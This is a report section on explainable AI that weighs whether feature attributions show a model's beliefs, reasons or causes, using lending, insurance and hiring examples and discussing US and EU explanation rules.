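For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. This result is close to what Dennett means by a real pattern, since one number captures much of the information in 16 answers. It also weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's doubts about finding stable beliefs from behaviour alone, at least for questions about a single uncertain fact.

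But the insurer's model would pass a test like this trivially, because it calculates one accident risk for Sarah and every decision about her premium follows from that number. Passing would show at most that the model has something like a degree of belief about Sarah, not that it has a belief about night driving.

### What input influence can contribute

Attributions calculated from a model's outputs can't show how the model works inside. Two networks whose outputs and baselines always match would have identical Shapley values and integrated gradients, even if one worked out that Dallas is in Texas and the other had memorised every answer. So these attributions can't settle whether a model has beliefs in Fodor's sense.

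Input-influence explanations can still help researchers decide where to look. With a fixed baseline or marginal Shapley values, a nonzero score means that the input can affect the output by some route, which researchers can then search for. A score of zero does not rule out an effect, because effects can cancel out, as they do at 850 miles a month in the bending model.

Influence is more informative when researchers calculate it for an internal state instead of the final output. For example, they could test which words affect a probe's reading. If the "not" in "Penguins cannot fly" barely changed the reading, they would have good reason to doubt that the probe was measuring truth.

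Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with a question about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below her ribs. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but units for it became active. The units for pregnancy contributed most to this, followed by those for blood pressure. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia units, it suggested asking about a loss of appetite instead, which fits the other illness it had represented. The influences showed which units had activated the pre-eclampsia units, and the suppression confirmed that the pre-eclampsia units affected the model's suggestion.

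An insurer could investigate its own network in this way, but a customer with a list of five factors couldn't. Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, argues that strong trust based on explanations requires access to the structures a model has learned, and that reliable prediction isn't enough. Zerilli doesn't accept that requirement, because he treats an algorithm's beliefs as functional analogues of human ones and makes no claim about what is inside the network. His position protects the belief reading from most objections in this debate, but it also leaves successful predictions as the only evidence that can support it.

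## Deciding whether an influence is a reason

Even if researchers examined the insurer's network and found a state that represented night driving, Sarah could still ask whether night driving was a reason for her premium. People use "because" for several kinds of explanation, and a list of influences doesn't show which kind it is.

### Causes, reasons and justifications

Suppose a loan officer refuses an application late on a Friday. She is tired, and would have approved it on Monday morning. The applicant's accent makes her think he is unreliable. His debts are five times his income, but she never reads that part of the file.

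| Why did she refuse? | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Because she was tired | A cause of the decision |
| Because his accent made him seem unreliable | A reason she acted on |
| Because his debts were five times his income | A justification for refusing |

In philosophy, a motivating reason is the consideration someone acted on, and a normative reason is a fact that supports the action. A motivating reason can be false. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who eats spinach because they mistakenly believe it is a good source of iron. If the loan officer had read about the debts and refused the loan because of them, the debts would have been a cause of the refusal, the officer's reason for it and a justification for it.

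In the psychologist Bertram Malle's model of how people explain behaviour in everyday life, people first distinguish intentional from unintentional behaviour. For intentional behaviour, they can give reasons, which are usually the person's beliefs and desires. They can also describe the background to those reasons, such as upbringing, mood or culture, or explain what enabled the action to succeed. Giving a reason implies that an agent took something into account and acted on it. Background causes don't imply this, and the person may not even know about them. Citing them tends to make the person look less rational and less in control.

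"Night driving raised the predicted risk" describes a cause and doesn't imply that anyone considered Sarah's night driving. But if the insurer writes to Sarah, "you missed the cheapest tier because of your night driving", her night driving sounds like the insurer's reason, since companies set prices intentionally.

One sign of an intention is that someone who is blocked will try another route. Romeo would climb a wall to reach Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at the wall. By this test, the insurer's trained model has no intentions, because it won't try to find out when Sarah drives if the insurer blanks out the night-driving field. Training comes a little closer to passing, because a model trained without that field might learn to rely on something correlated with it, such as shift work. But the developers chose the goal of accurate prediction, so any intention in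 training is theirs.

### Why a difference maker may not be enough

Taylor argues that people who want automated decisions explained are often asking for something the system can't provide. Her argument has six steps:

1. A good explanation of a decision identifies something that made a difference to it, in a way that suits the needs of the person asking.
2. People want explanations so that they can get a better result next time, check whether a decision was fair, or find out whether a system harms society.
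3. To judge fairness or social harm, they often need to know why a factor made a difference.
4. Answering that question means giving a reason, which includes the motivation and justification for counting the factor.
5. An opaque automated system has no reasons of its own, and the organisation behind it usually keeps its reasons hidden.
6. It is therefore better to judge such systems by their outcomes.

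The same event can require very different explanations, depending on what the person asking needs to know. An engineer who asks about a stolen car may want to know how the glass broke, while a friend of the thief wants to know why he stole it. Taylor also describes a viewer who learns that YouTube recommended a video because it resembles others he has watched. This seems harmless, but it seems more exploitative if those videos were about conspiracy theories and the site relied on similarity because people who watch such videos are more likely to binge.

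In her mortgage example, loan history could count as a sign of responsible borrowing or only as a sign of wealth. We can't tell which from an attribution, as an example with two imaginary banks shows. Each bank trains a model with a single input, whether the applicant has a long loan history. At each bank, half of past customers had a long history and half were affluent. Loan history was unrelated to wealth at the first bank, but at the second, five in six customers with a long history were affluent, compared with one in six of the others.

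| Past customers | Defaulted at the first bank | Defaulted at the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent, long loan history | 10% | 5% |
| Affluent, no long history | 30% | 5% |
| Less affluent, long loan history | 10% | 35% |
| Less affluent, no long history | 30% | 35% |

At both banks, 10% of customers with a long history defaulted, and 30% of those without one did. Both banks therefore end up with the same model, which predicts a 10% risk for applicants with a long history and 30% for everyone else. At either bank, lacking a long history adds 20 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk, compared with a baseline applicant who has one.

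Loan history predicts repayment among equally wealthy people at the first bank, but not at the second. If the second bank refuses everyone with a predicted risk of 30%, it will turn away wealthy applicants without a loan history, although only 5% of such customers defaulted.

The two models are identical and the difference is in the customers' records, so a more detailed explanation of the model would not help. Replacing the models with interpretable ones would not help either, since a model with one yes-or-no input is already about as interpretable as a model can be.

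This supports Taylor's claim that people may need to know why a factor made a difference, but it casts some doubt on her next claim, that the answer has to be a reason. A bank can use statistics to find out whether loan history predicts repayment among equally wealthy people, without knowing anybody's motives. Why the bank's staff let loan history count at all is a separate question, and its answer is a reason in the full sense. Staff at the second bank may sincerely think that a long loan history shows responsibility. That would be a respectable motive for using it, but their own records would not support that belief.

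Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud to explain why it rained. She also doubts that anyone can reliably identify even which factors make a difference in the most complex systems. She rejects the reply that an explanation need only exist in principle, arguing that people want explanations so they can use them.

### What a person with expert knowledge can judge

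Zerilli thinks people often need much less. On his view, someone who knows about prudent lending can assess the decision from a belief such as "applicants without a long loan history are more likely to default". He doesn't claim that the explanation shows the decision was good.

The two banks are a difficult case for him. A lending expert would hear the same stated belief about each bank, and would probably accept loan history as a normal thing for a lender to consider. The belief could lead the expert to suspect that loan history was standing in for wealth, but the expert would need the repayment records to check.

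The classifier that used snow to identify wolves is a much better example for Zerilli, because almost everyone knows enough to object. But it is a little hasty to dismiss the classification. If wolves appear in snow more often than huskies do, then snow is evidence about which animal is in a photograph, and a ranger with a blurred picture might sensibly use it. Snow was bad evidence here because of the training photographs. Someone who knew all about wolves but nothing about those photographs would find the reliance on snow suspicious, but couldn't tell how often it would cause mistakes.

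Judging the classifier by its outcomes would also work, but only if the test photographs included huskies in snow and wolves on grass, where its errors would show. The classifier would look excellent on new photographs collected in the same way as the training photographs.

The medical model that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, an example Zerilli takes from Caruana and colleagues (2015), is a harder case. Its belief is true of the patients in the records, but some invented death rates show why it could still be dangerous:

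| Pneumonia patients | Treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 10% |
| With asthma | Intensive, as in the records | 5% |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 20% |

An influence can justify a prediction without justifying a decision based on it. A model trained on the records would correctly predict a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma, and an attribution would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk by five percentage points. Asthma justifies a lower estimate if the hospital wants to predict how many patients will die under its present practices. But it is a terrible reason to withhold intensive treatment, because the low death rate depends on that treatment.

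For such cases, Zerilli proposes a deeper explanation of the system. He adds that some correlations have no known explanation, so even a rich account of the system may not be enough to assess the decision. Still, he thinks it would be rash to reject such a finding just because it is counterintuitive. But if the records don't include treatment, studying the network more closely won't reveal the problem, because the missing information is about how hospitals treat people with asthma.

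The belief might still be useful. Many doctors would be surprised to see that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk, and would want to know why. Relying on outcomes would be worse in this case, because the predictions would be accurate on past records. The harm would appear only after the hospital acted on the predictions and patients died.

### Why it is easier to discredit a decision than to vindicate one

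If snow determined the label, the label was badly supported, whatever else the classifier took into account. One improper influence can be enough to object to a decision, but showing that a decision was sound requires much more. The reader has to know that the list of influences is complete, that the inputs combine sensibly, and that none of them is a proxy for something improper. As the asthma example shows, the prediction must also be a suitable basis for the action. At the second bank, a list with one accurate and respectable item would still mislead the reader into thinking the decision was sound.

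An objection also assumes that the model used the factor. Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input that the model ignores, so a customer who relied on them might wrongly accuse a lender. A second assumption is that the factor affected the result. If Sarah would have missed the cheapest tier even without her night driving, a successful objection to that factor would not get her a better price. The person objecting must also be right that the factor is improper. A doctor who dismissed the asthma finding as nonsense, for example, would be wrong about the records.

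A decision made on a bad basis can still be correct. A photograph that the classifier labelled "wolf" because of the snow may well show a wolf. The sensible response is to make the decision again without the bad factor.

An explanation that lists no objectionable inputs is weak evidence that a decision was fair. Baum and colleagues imagine that Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a recommendation system that discriminates against April, a Black applicant. The explanation may not mention race or gender, and might instead list her university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert could become suspicious if he knew that the university was historically Black and the neighbourhood mainly Black. Someone who didn't know this would see nothing wrong with the list. The expertise that Zerilli relies on would therefore have to include knowledge of society as well as of recruitment.

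### Whether the listed factors were the actual ones

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) doubt that post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP identify the actual reasons for a decision. They imagine a prisoner who asks a judge's clerk why he didn't get parole. The clerk sees from that morning's decisions that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner hadn't, so the clerk gives this as the reason. But the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had been wearing a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted the decisions equally well.

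Babic and Cohen say that an explanation algorithm can't tell these two stories apart. This criticism applies to a method that only looks for patterns in past decisions, but not to LIME, which runs the model again on altered inputs. LIME is like a clerk who can send the same file back to the judge, first with a diploma added and then with a different T-shirt, and see whether each change affects the ruling.

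Their point about planning is stronger. They invented 150 law school applicants and trained a small neural network to decide whom to admit based on undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the admission test. The network made six mistakes, compared with nine for a linear model. They then explained the network's curved boundary with a straight line that matched it closely for typical applicants. According to the line, an applicant with an LSAT score of 175 would need a grade average of about 3.0. The network required at least 3.4, so an applicant who relied on the explanation could waste a year.

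Babic and Cohen recognise that LIME would fit a different line for each applicant. They consider this a further fault, because applicants who compared their explanations would find that the school had given them inconsistent rules. They compare this to someone who turns down a date, saying they never go out with men under six feet tall, and a month later is seeing a man of 5 feet 8.

But two explanations can differ without either being false. For example, the lender can truthfully cite debt to an applicant with a low income but not to one with a higher income. The person in the dating story stated a general rule. A local explanation is not a general rule, and the law school would mislead applicants if it presented it as one.

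The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield questions whether the actual reasons for an algorithm's decision matter. In Babic and Cohen's account, she argues that a bank can justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score, whether or not that factor drove the decision. She is concerned with whether the decision follows the community's rules.

Babic and Cohen reply that people can't plan around a justification that had no effect on the decision. They imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. If the first pilot slows down because of thick cloud but says it was because the gap between them had grown, the second pilot won't know to slow down the next time there is cloud, and the two may crash.

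Another of their examples seems to me the more convincing answer to Hadfield. A racist judge gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, which he never holds against white defendants. Each sentence has an acceptable justification, and the discrimination appears only when someone compares the cases. A rule that required only a legitimate justification for each sentence would let him continue.

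Courts accept judges' stated reasons without checking their motives. Babic and Cohen think this is tolerable because people often can't know their own motives, so demanding them would be pointless. Developers don't have this excuse, because they can choose an interpretable model and disclose what determined its output. This directly challenges Zerilli's view that the same standard should normally apply to people and machines. Still, Babic and Cohen don't want to require interpretable models everywhere, since some tasks would lose accuracy. They tentatively support banning opaque models in certain cases involving democratic freedoms or procedural justice.

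They use "motivating reasons" to mean the factors that causally connect an algorithm's inputs to its prediction, which this report calls causes. Even if both mortgage banks disclosed these causes perfectly, their customers still wouldn't know whether loan history was standing in for wealth.

### Influence and blame

Causes are also a poor basis for blame. Babic and Cohen describe a doctor who orders unnecessary tests to increase the bill and happens to find a rare tumour. The patient benefits, but the doctor still deserves blame because of his motive. They then imagine a system that gives a patient low priority for a kidney, with an explanation that lists age and gender as important factors. The patient might condemn the algorithm as sexist, but if the explanation is inaccurate, the patient is angry about something that never happened.

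Babic and Cohen accept that an algorithm can be a proper target of resentment, a view Babic defended in earlier work with Zoë Johnson King. Taylor thinks demanding reasons from an automated system is as misguided as blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car.

Even with an accurate attribution, the patient would not know whom to blame. Gender might have affected the kidney score because it was medically relevant, because the records were biased or because someone deliberately chose to disadvantage women. To blame anyone fairly, the patient would need to find out who included gender as an input and what they knew about its effects.

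### Systems designed to give reasons

Baum and colleagues think a system could have reasons in a weaker sense that doesn't require awareness. They count a piece of information as one of the system's motivating reasons if it plays a certain role in determining the recommendation. They want systems to present these reasons to a person who makes the final decision and can be held responsible for it.

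In a fuller version of their example, Herbert considers April one of the three best applicants, but the system leaves her out of its top three. A trustworthy organisation has certified the system as reliable, though Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden biases. Without an explanation, he can't tell whether the system's ranking reflects bias or something he missed, so either following or overruling the system would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for the result, because he can't know whether he is wronging April or harming the company.

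The system might have found that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. A plain list of influences would convey this badly. Suppose that her degree, her languages and her experience abroad each add one point, but that anyone with all three loses six points because they are likely to leave. April then scores three points less than an applicant with none of them. Shapley values divide the six-point penalty equally among the three strengths, so each gets an influence of minus one. To Herbert, the system would seem to mark applicants down for good degrees and foreign languages, and he might dismiss a sensible warning as absurd.

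Baum and colleagues therefore want an explanation to include the role and strength of each consideration. In another version, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system gives her no credit for the degree and treats the bribe as evidence of poor character. Herbert would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. He would not learn whether the bribe had cancelled the value of the degree, counted against her character, or both. He might agree with one judgement and reject the other.

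Baum and colleagues propose this for future systems and don't present a working one. They suggest building a simpler model that makes similar recommendations in similar cases, and using LIME's output as a starting point for extracting reasons. They leave open how many reasons to show and how to represent the connections between them. An approximation could also misrepresent the original system's reasons, a complaint Babic and Cohen make about existing methods.

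The weaker sense of "reason" doesn't solve the mortgage problem either, because "no long loan history" would be the system's reason at both banks. But the proposal does involve a person who can have reasons in the ordinary sense. If Herbert learns that April is likely to leave soon, he can check the evidence, decide how much it matters and defend his decision to her. He can do this only if the company gives him enough time and lets him disagree with the system.

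### Reasons that readers supply themselves

People readily see intentions where there are none. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions, emotions and personalities.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a similar reaction to language software. If a program always translates "doctor" as male, users may say it believes all doctors are men, though it has no explicit system of beliefs. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution and distinguish it from causal attribution, which identifies the steps that led to the output. They argue that an explanation can describe those steps accurately and still lead people to infer the wrong intent.

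Models that classify text in two stages illustrate the problem. The first stage selects some of the words, which serve as the explanation, and the second makes a prediction from those words alone. This explanation seems more trustworthy than one added after training, because the second stage has no access to the rest of the text. A reader will probably assume that the model picked out the important words and then judged what they meant.

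The first stage could instead make the decision itself and encode it in its selection of words. For example, it might select words near the beginning of a favourable film review and near the end of an unfavourable one. The second stage could then give the right answer without using the meaning of the words. To test whether such a code was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict the models' decisions from the positions of the selected words, without seeing the words. On film reviews, it scored 69.1 for one model and 54.2 for another, where guessing would score 50. This shows that the positions contained information about the decision but, as they acknowledge, doesn't prove that the models used it.

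Under another proposed order, the model predicts first, then selects words as evidence and checks that they support the prediction. Readers would then be less likely to imagine a process that never took place. This makes the explanation's role clearer, but words that support a prediction may still justify it poorly, just as snow was a poor justification for predicting "wolf".

### Asking the organisation and checking the outcomes

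Taylor allows that an automated system might have reasons by proxy, meaning the reasons of the company or institution that uses it. Sarah's question about why night driving affected her premium then becomes several questions, only some of which are about reasons.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why does the insurer record night trips? | The reasons of the staff who chose the inputs |
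| Why do night trips raise the predicted risk so much? | The past claims and the training procedure |
| Why is the cut-off for the cheapest tier where it is? | The reasons of the staff who set prices |
| How much did night trips add to Sarah's predicted risk? | An attribution, given a baseline |

Perhaps nobody at the insurer chose the weight on night driving, so there may be no reason for its exact size. But people chose the inputs, the training data and the cut-off, and they can explain those choices. Taylor notes that if a secretive company adopted a more open policy, people could reasonably ask it for its reasons, whereas no change of policy will make a neural network an agent.

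She also warns that a right to such explanations would subject companies to much more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. To establish this right, one must show that the explanations are valuable enough to justify the burden of providing them. The burden would be smaller if companies had to record their reasons for choosing inputs and cut-offs once for each model, instead of investigating every customer's case.

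Taylor prefers to look at the effects of decisions. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. Similarly, a critic of an automated system doesn't need evidence of bad intentions. When an algorithm replaced school exams in the United Kingdom in 2020, it used schools' expected performance and gave lower grades to students from underperforming schools. On Taylor's approach, an unjust result like this is enough to warrant a response.

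Outcomes can also distinguish the two mortgage banks. If applicants resemble past customers and each bank refuses everyone with a predicted risk of 30%, the first bank turns away half of its affluent applicants and half of its less affluent ones. The second turns away 17% of its affluent applicants and 83% of the others. No explanation of the model could have revealed this difference, because both banks use the same model.

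A gap in refusals doesn't prove that a bank is treating people unfairly. If less affluent people at a third bank also tended to lack a long loan history, but loan history predicted repayment equally well at every level of wealth, its refusal rates would match the second bank's. An auditor could tell the two banks apart by comparing repayment among equally wealthy customers, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

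Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve all the purposes people want explanations for, including control over their own lives. A less affluent applicant could learn from an audit that the second bank turns away most people like her. But she would still have to ask about her own application to find out that a longer loan history would have got her the mortgage.

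## Wording the explanation for the person affected

An American bank that refuses a mortgage has to give reasons even if philosophers doubt that its model has any. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to a statement of specific reasons when a lender turns them down, closes their account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise their credit limit. Regulation B, which puts the act into effect, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. As the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B.)

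### What American law means by a reason

The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, uses "reason" to mean much less than Taylor does. The stated reasons must accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". That is even less informative than Sarah's plus and minus signs, because it doesn't tell the applicant whether the figure was too high or too low.

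The two banks whose identical models relied on loan history could therefore send identical notices giving "loan history" as the reason. Neither would have to investigate whether loan history was a proxy for wealth. Under the commentary, a lender must disclose a reason such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The commentary is much stricter about accuracy. Hadfield argued that a bank could justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, but the commentary rules this out for the notice. When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that they reviewed. The tired loan officer who never read about the applicant's debts couldn't give them as her reason, although they would have justified the refusal.

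The same rule restricts the choice of attribution method. When a lender uses a scoring system, the notice may cite only factors that the system scored. Marginal Shapley values are safer for choosing these reasons than conditional ones, which can credit an input that the model ignores and so could lead the lender to break the rule.

Even an accurate attribution of the score can miss the reason for a refusal. Some lenders reject anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score, and the commentary requires them to disclose that specific factor. Others combine a score with a human review, and must take their reasons from the stage the applicant failed. If the score fell between passing and failing, and a person then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages.

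### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It describes two acceptable ways to choose them. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. These invented figures show that the choice can matter:

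| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 30 | 32 |
| Loan history | 10 | 22 | 20 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is furthest behind on debt (15 points) and loan history (12). Compared with all applicants, she is furthest behind on income (20) and debt (17). A lender that gives two reasons could cite either pair, and she wouldn't know that another comparison would have changed her notice.

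The two methods that regulators have approved are feature attributions with different baselines. In a points system, where the factors' points are added together, an applicant's shortfall on a factor from the average of all applicants is that factor's marginal Shapley value with its sign reversed. The other method makes the same calculation but compares the applicant with people who qualified by a small margin, which is probably more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time.

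The calculation is harder for a model with interactions, such as our lending model, because the lender must first decide how to divide each interaction's effect between the factors. The commentary accepts any method that gives results "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity when a model has no separate factor scores.

A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires something closer to a list of influences. A company that uses a credit score in an adverse decision must disclose the key factors that lowered the score, usually no more than four, in order of their effect. This duty extends to insurers, so an American insurer that had used Sarah's credit score against her would have to give her such a list. A lender that refuses credit has a separate duty to explain why, and according to the commentary, disclosing what lowered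 the applicant's credit score does not satisfy it.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders could not excuse themselves by claiming their technology was too complicated to understand. Lenders could not use an algorithm that prevented them from giving accurate and specific reasons. A note added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders who relied on them had to be able to check the approximation, and the CFPB warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

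The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses lenders who tick the nearest reason on a sample form. Suppose an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession. The lender may think profession matters because it predicts future earnings, but giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably still break the rules. A lender can create the same problem by restating an attribution as a belief. "The algorithm thinks you will earn less" replaces the factor the model used with someone's theory of why it mattered.

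The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In a Federal Register notice (2025) that also covered dozens of other documents, it said that it would now issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", pending a review.

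Lenders must still give reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from the act and Regulation B. The circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own, and the rule about factors "actually considered or scored" remains in the commentary. Lenders no longer have an explicit statement that opacity is no defence, or the warning about checking post hoc explanations. They may also have less reason to fear a federal investigation if their notices are inaccurate.

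Another change may matter more to people who agree with Taylor that we should judge automated systems by their outcomes. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that, since 21 July 2026, the regulation has expressly excluded the "effects test". Under that test, people could challenge a lending practice for disproportionately harming a protected group, without showing that the lender intended to. The other changes Cooley lists concern the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not notices of reasons. Without the effects test, critics depend more on evidence about how and why the lender used a factor, which the notice doesn't have to provide.

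Some states are adding their own duties. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, though a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement. Companies must send further disclosures within 30 days of an adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced. Lenders can use their federal notices if those also meet the state's requirements. People can ask to see and correct the data behind the decision, and can request a human review where this is commercially reasonable. A human review would let someone in Herbert's position reconsider a recommendation like the one against April.

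### What European courts expect

European law requires more explanation, at least when a company makes a significant decision automatically. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit check to refuse someone a contract that would have cost €10 a month.

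The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer can see.

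Zerilli could welcome the remark about formulas, since he also thinks technical detail can make an explanation worse. But the words "actually applied" are a reason to reject a brief belief that predicts the result from the wrong factor. The Court's suggestion about different data describes a sensitivity explanation. An attribution can't replace it, because models with the same Shapley values can respond differently when an applicant clears her debt.

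Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect people and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that price life and health insurance but not car insurance, so Sarah could not use this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed the main duties for the listed systems to 2 December 2027. Our loan applicant may have to wait until then, because the right depends on the system counting as high-risk.

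### "The algorithm considers"

None of these laws requires a lender to describe its model's beliefs, but researchers who develop explanation methods often write as if models had minds. Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023) give the example "the algorithm considers these features important" in *Mindful Explanations*. They searched 3,533 papers on explainable AI and extracted 12,893 sentences or clauses in which a word such as "model" or "algorithm" was the subject. They used software to group these by similarity into 835 clusters, then examined 46 of the clusters by hand.

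| Type of phrase | Example | Sentences in the clusters they identified |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical | The model learns, or predicts | 229 |
| Awareness | The model considers, or takes into account | 73 |
| Agency | The model makes a decision | 52 |

The researchers did not examine most of the clusters, and those they did examine also contained other verbs, so these numbers are not rates for the whole field. Many of the sentences with "considers" also seem to have little to do with explaining AI. The most typical ones describe models of cloud computing, wireless networks and vehicle communications, where "the model considers two techniques" probably means that its designers included both. The study shows that such phrases occur in this literature, but not how common they are in explanations of machine-learning decisions.

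An experiment by Hindennach and colleagues is useful for anyone who has to write a notice. They analysed answers from 199 people, who each read one of five versions of a story about a farming company. In the story, an AI model manages the company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser, which pollutes the groundwater and makes many people ill. One version said that the model "can make decisions" and, after mentioning the pollution, added, "The model considers this." Another said that the model performed calculations on agricultural data and that the information about pollution "has an influence on the model's output". A third gave no explanation. The other two featured a robot called Jarvis, who was said to know about the pollution in one version and not to know about it in the other.

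People rated how aware the system was of the potential outcome and how responsible it was for that outcome. After learning that the experts who created the system knew about the side effects, they rated the experts and the system again. The table gives each estimate in standard deviations on the scale that the researchers assumed underlies the seven-point ratings. Under their statistical model, each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

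| Rating, compared with no explanation | "Considers" | "Has an influence" |
|---|---|---|
| System's awareness | +0.84 (0.41 to 1.28) | +0.23 (−0.20 to 0.67) |
| System's responsibility, first rating | +0.18 (−0.38 to 0.72) | −0.01 (−0.58 to 0.55) |

Explanations that used the word "considers" clearly made the system seem more aware than no explanation did. This may not be surprising, since a reader told that the model considers the pollution could reasonably take this as information about the model and repeat it when asked about awareness.

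The results for responsibility are weaker. After learning what the experts knew, people who had read no explanation lowered their rating of the system's responsibility by about 0.43, while those who had read "considers" hardly changed theirs. The "considers" group also seemed to blame the experts less. Hindennach and colleagues conclude that mind-attributing explanations can conceal human responsibility. But the ranges for these differences all include zero, so the wording may have had no effect on how people assigned responsibility.

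A company may be tempted to use such language because people like it. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain what vehicles did in 14 traffic scenarios, and another 382 to rate the explanations. The people giving explanations were as likely to refer to the mental states of self-driving cars as to those of human drivers. The raters scored explanations in terms of purpose above counterfactual ones, and the more an explanation seemed to be about purpose, the better and more trustworthy they found it.

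A self-driving car has a destination and will take another route if a road is closed, whereas a credit model only produces a score. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a much simpler algorithm, which decided whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Participants found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than statements of what had caused the result. A loan refusal based on a fixed cut-off is more like the alcohol test. If the lender wants to mention a purpose, such as limiting its losses, it should present it as the lender's own.

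### One refusal worded three ways

The lender could describe its refusal of our loan applicant, who has a low income and existing debt, in any of these ways:

- **Influence:** Your low income raised your predicted risk of default by 40 percentage points, and your existing debt raised it by 20.
- **Belief:** The algorithm believes that people with low incomes and existing debts are likely to default.
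- **Reason:** We refused your application because you have a low income and existing debt.

The Shapley calculation supports only some of these words.

| Words | Does the calculation support them? | What else the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Your low income", "your existing debt" | Yes, as factors the model used | Accurate records |
| "Raised" | Yes, compared with the baseline | A statement of the baseline |
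| "By 40", "by 20" | Only as shares of the difference | The name of the method |
| "People with low incomes and existing debts" | No | Tests on other applicants |
| "Likely to default" | No | The model's scores for them, and repayment records |
| "The algorithm believes" | No | Evidence that the belief predicts other decisions, or of a matching state inside the model |
| "We refused your application because" | No | The cut-off, and a test of what would have changed the decision |

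The influence version is closest to the calculation but is easy to misread. The applicant will probably assume that clearing her debt would lower her risk by 20 points, when it would lower it by 40. The belief version avoids that mistake because it describes low income and debt only in combination. It is also true of this model, which gives a 70% risk to everyone who has both. The lender could keep that advantage and drop the reference to belief by writing "our model predicts a high risk for people with both a low income and existing debt".

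The version that gives reasons is the natural one for an American notice, and the lender could defend it, since changing either factor would have reversed the decision. But "because" can also suggest that someone at the lender thought about her debt and had good grounds for counting it. To support that suggestion, the lender would have to explain its policy and show that debt predicts default among its low-income customers.

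A letter that adds the missing information could read:

> We refused your application because our scoring model predicted a 70% risk that you would default, and we refuse applications at 50% or above. The main factors were your low income and your existing debt. The model predicts a 10% risk for an applicant with a higher income and no debt. We used the Shapley method to divide the difference of 60 percentage points, and it assigned 40 points to your income and 20 to your debt. These shares do not show what would happen if you changed one factor, so we ran the model again without your debt and left your other details unchanged. It predicted a 30% risk, and we would have approved your application.

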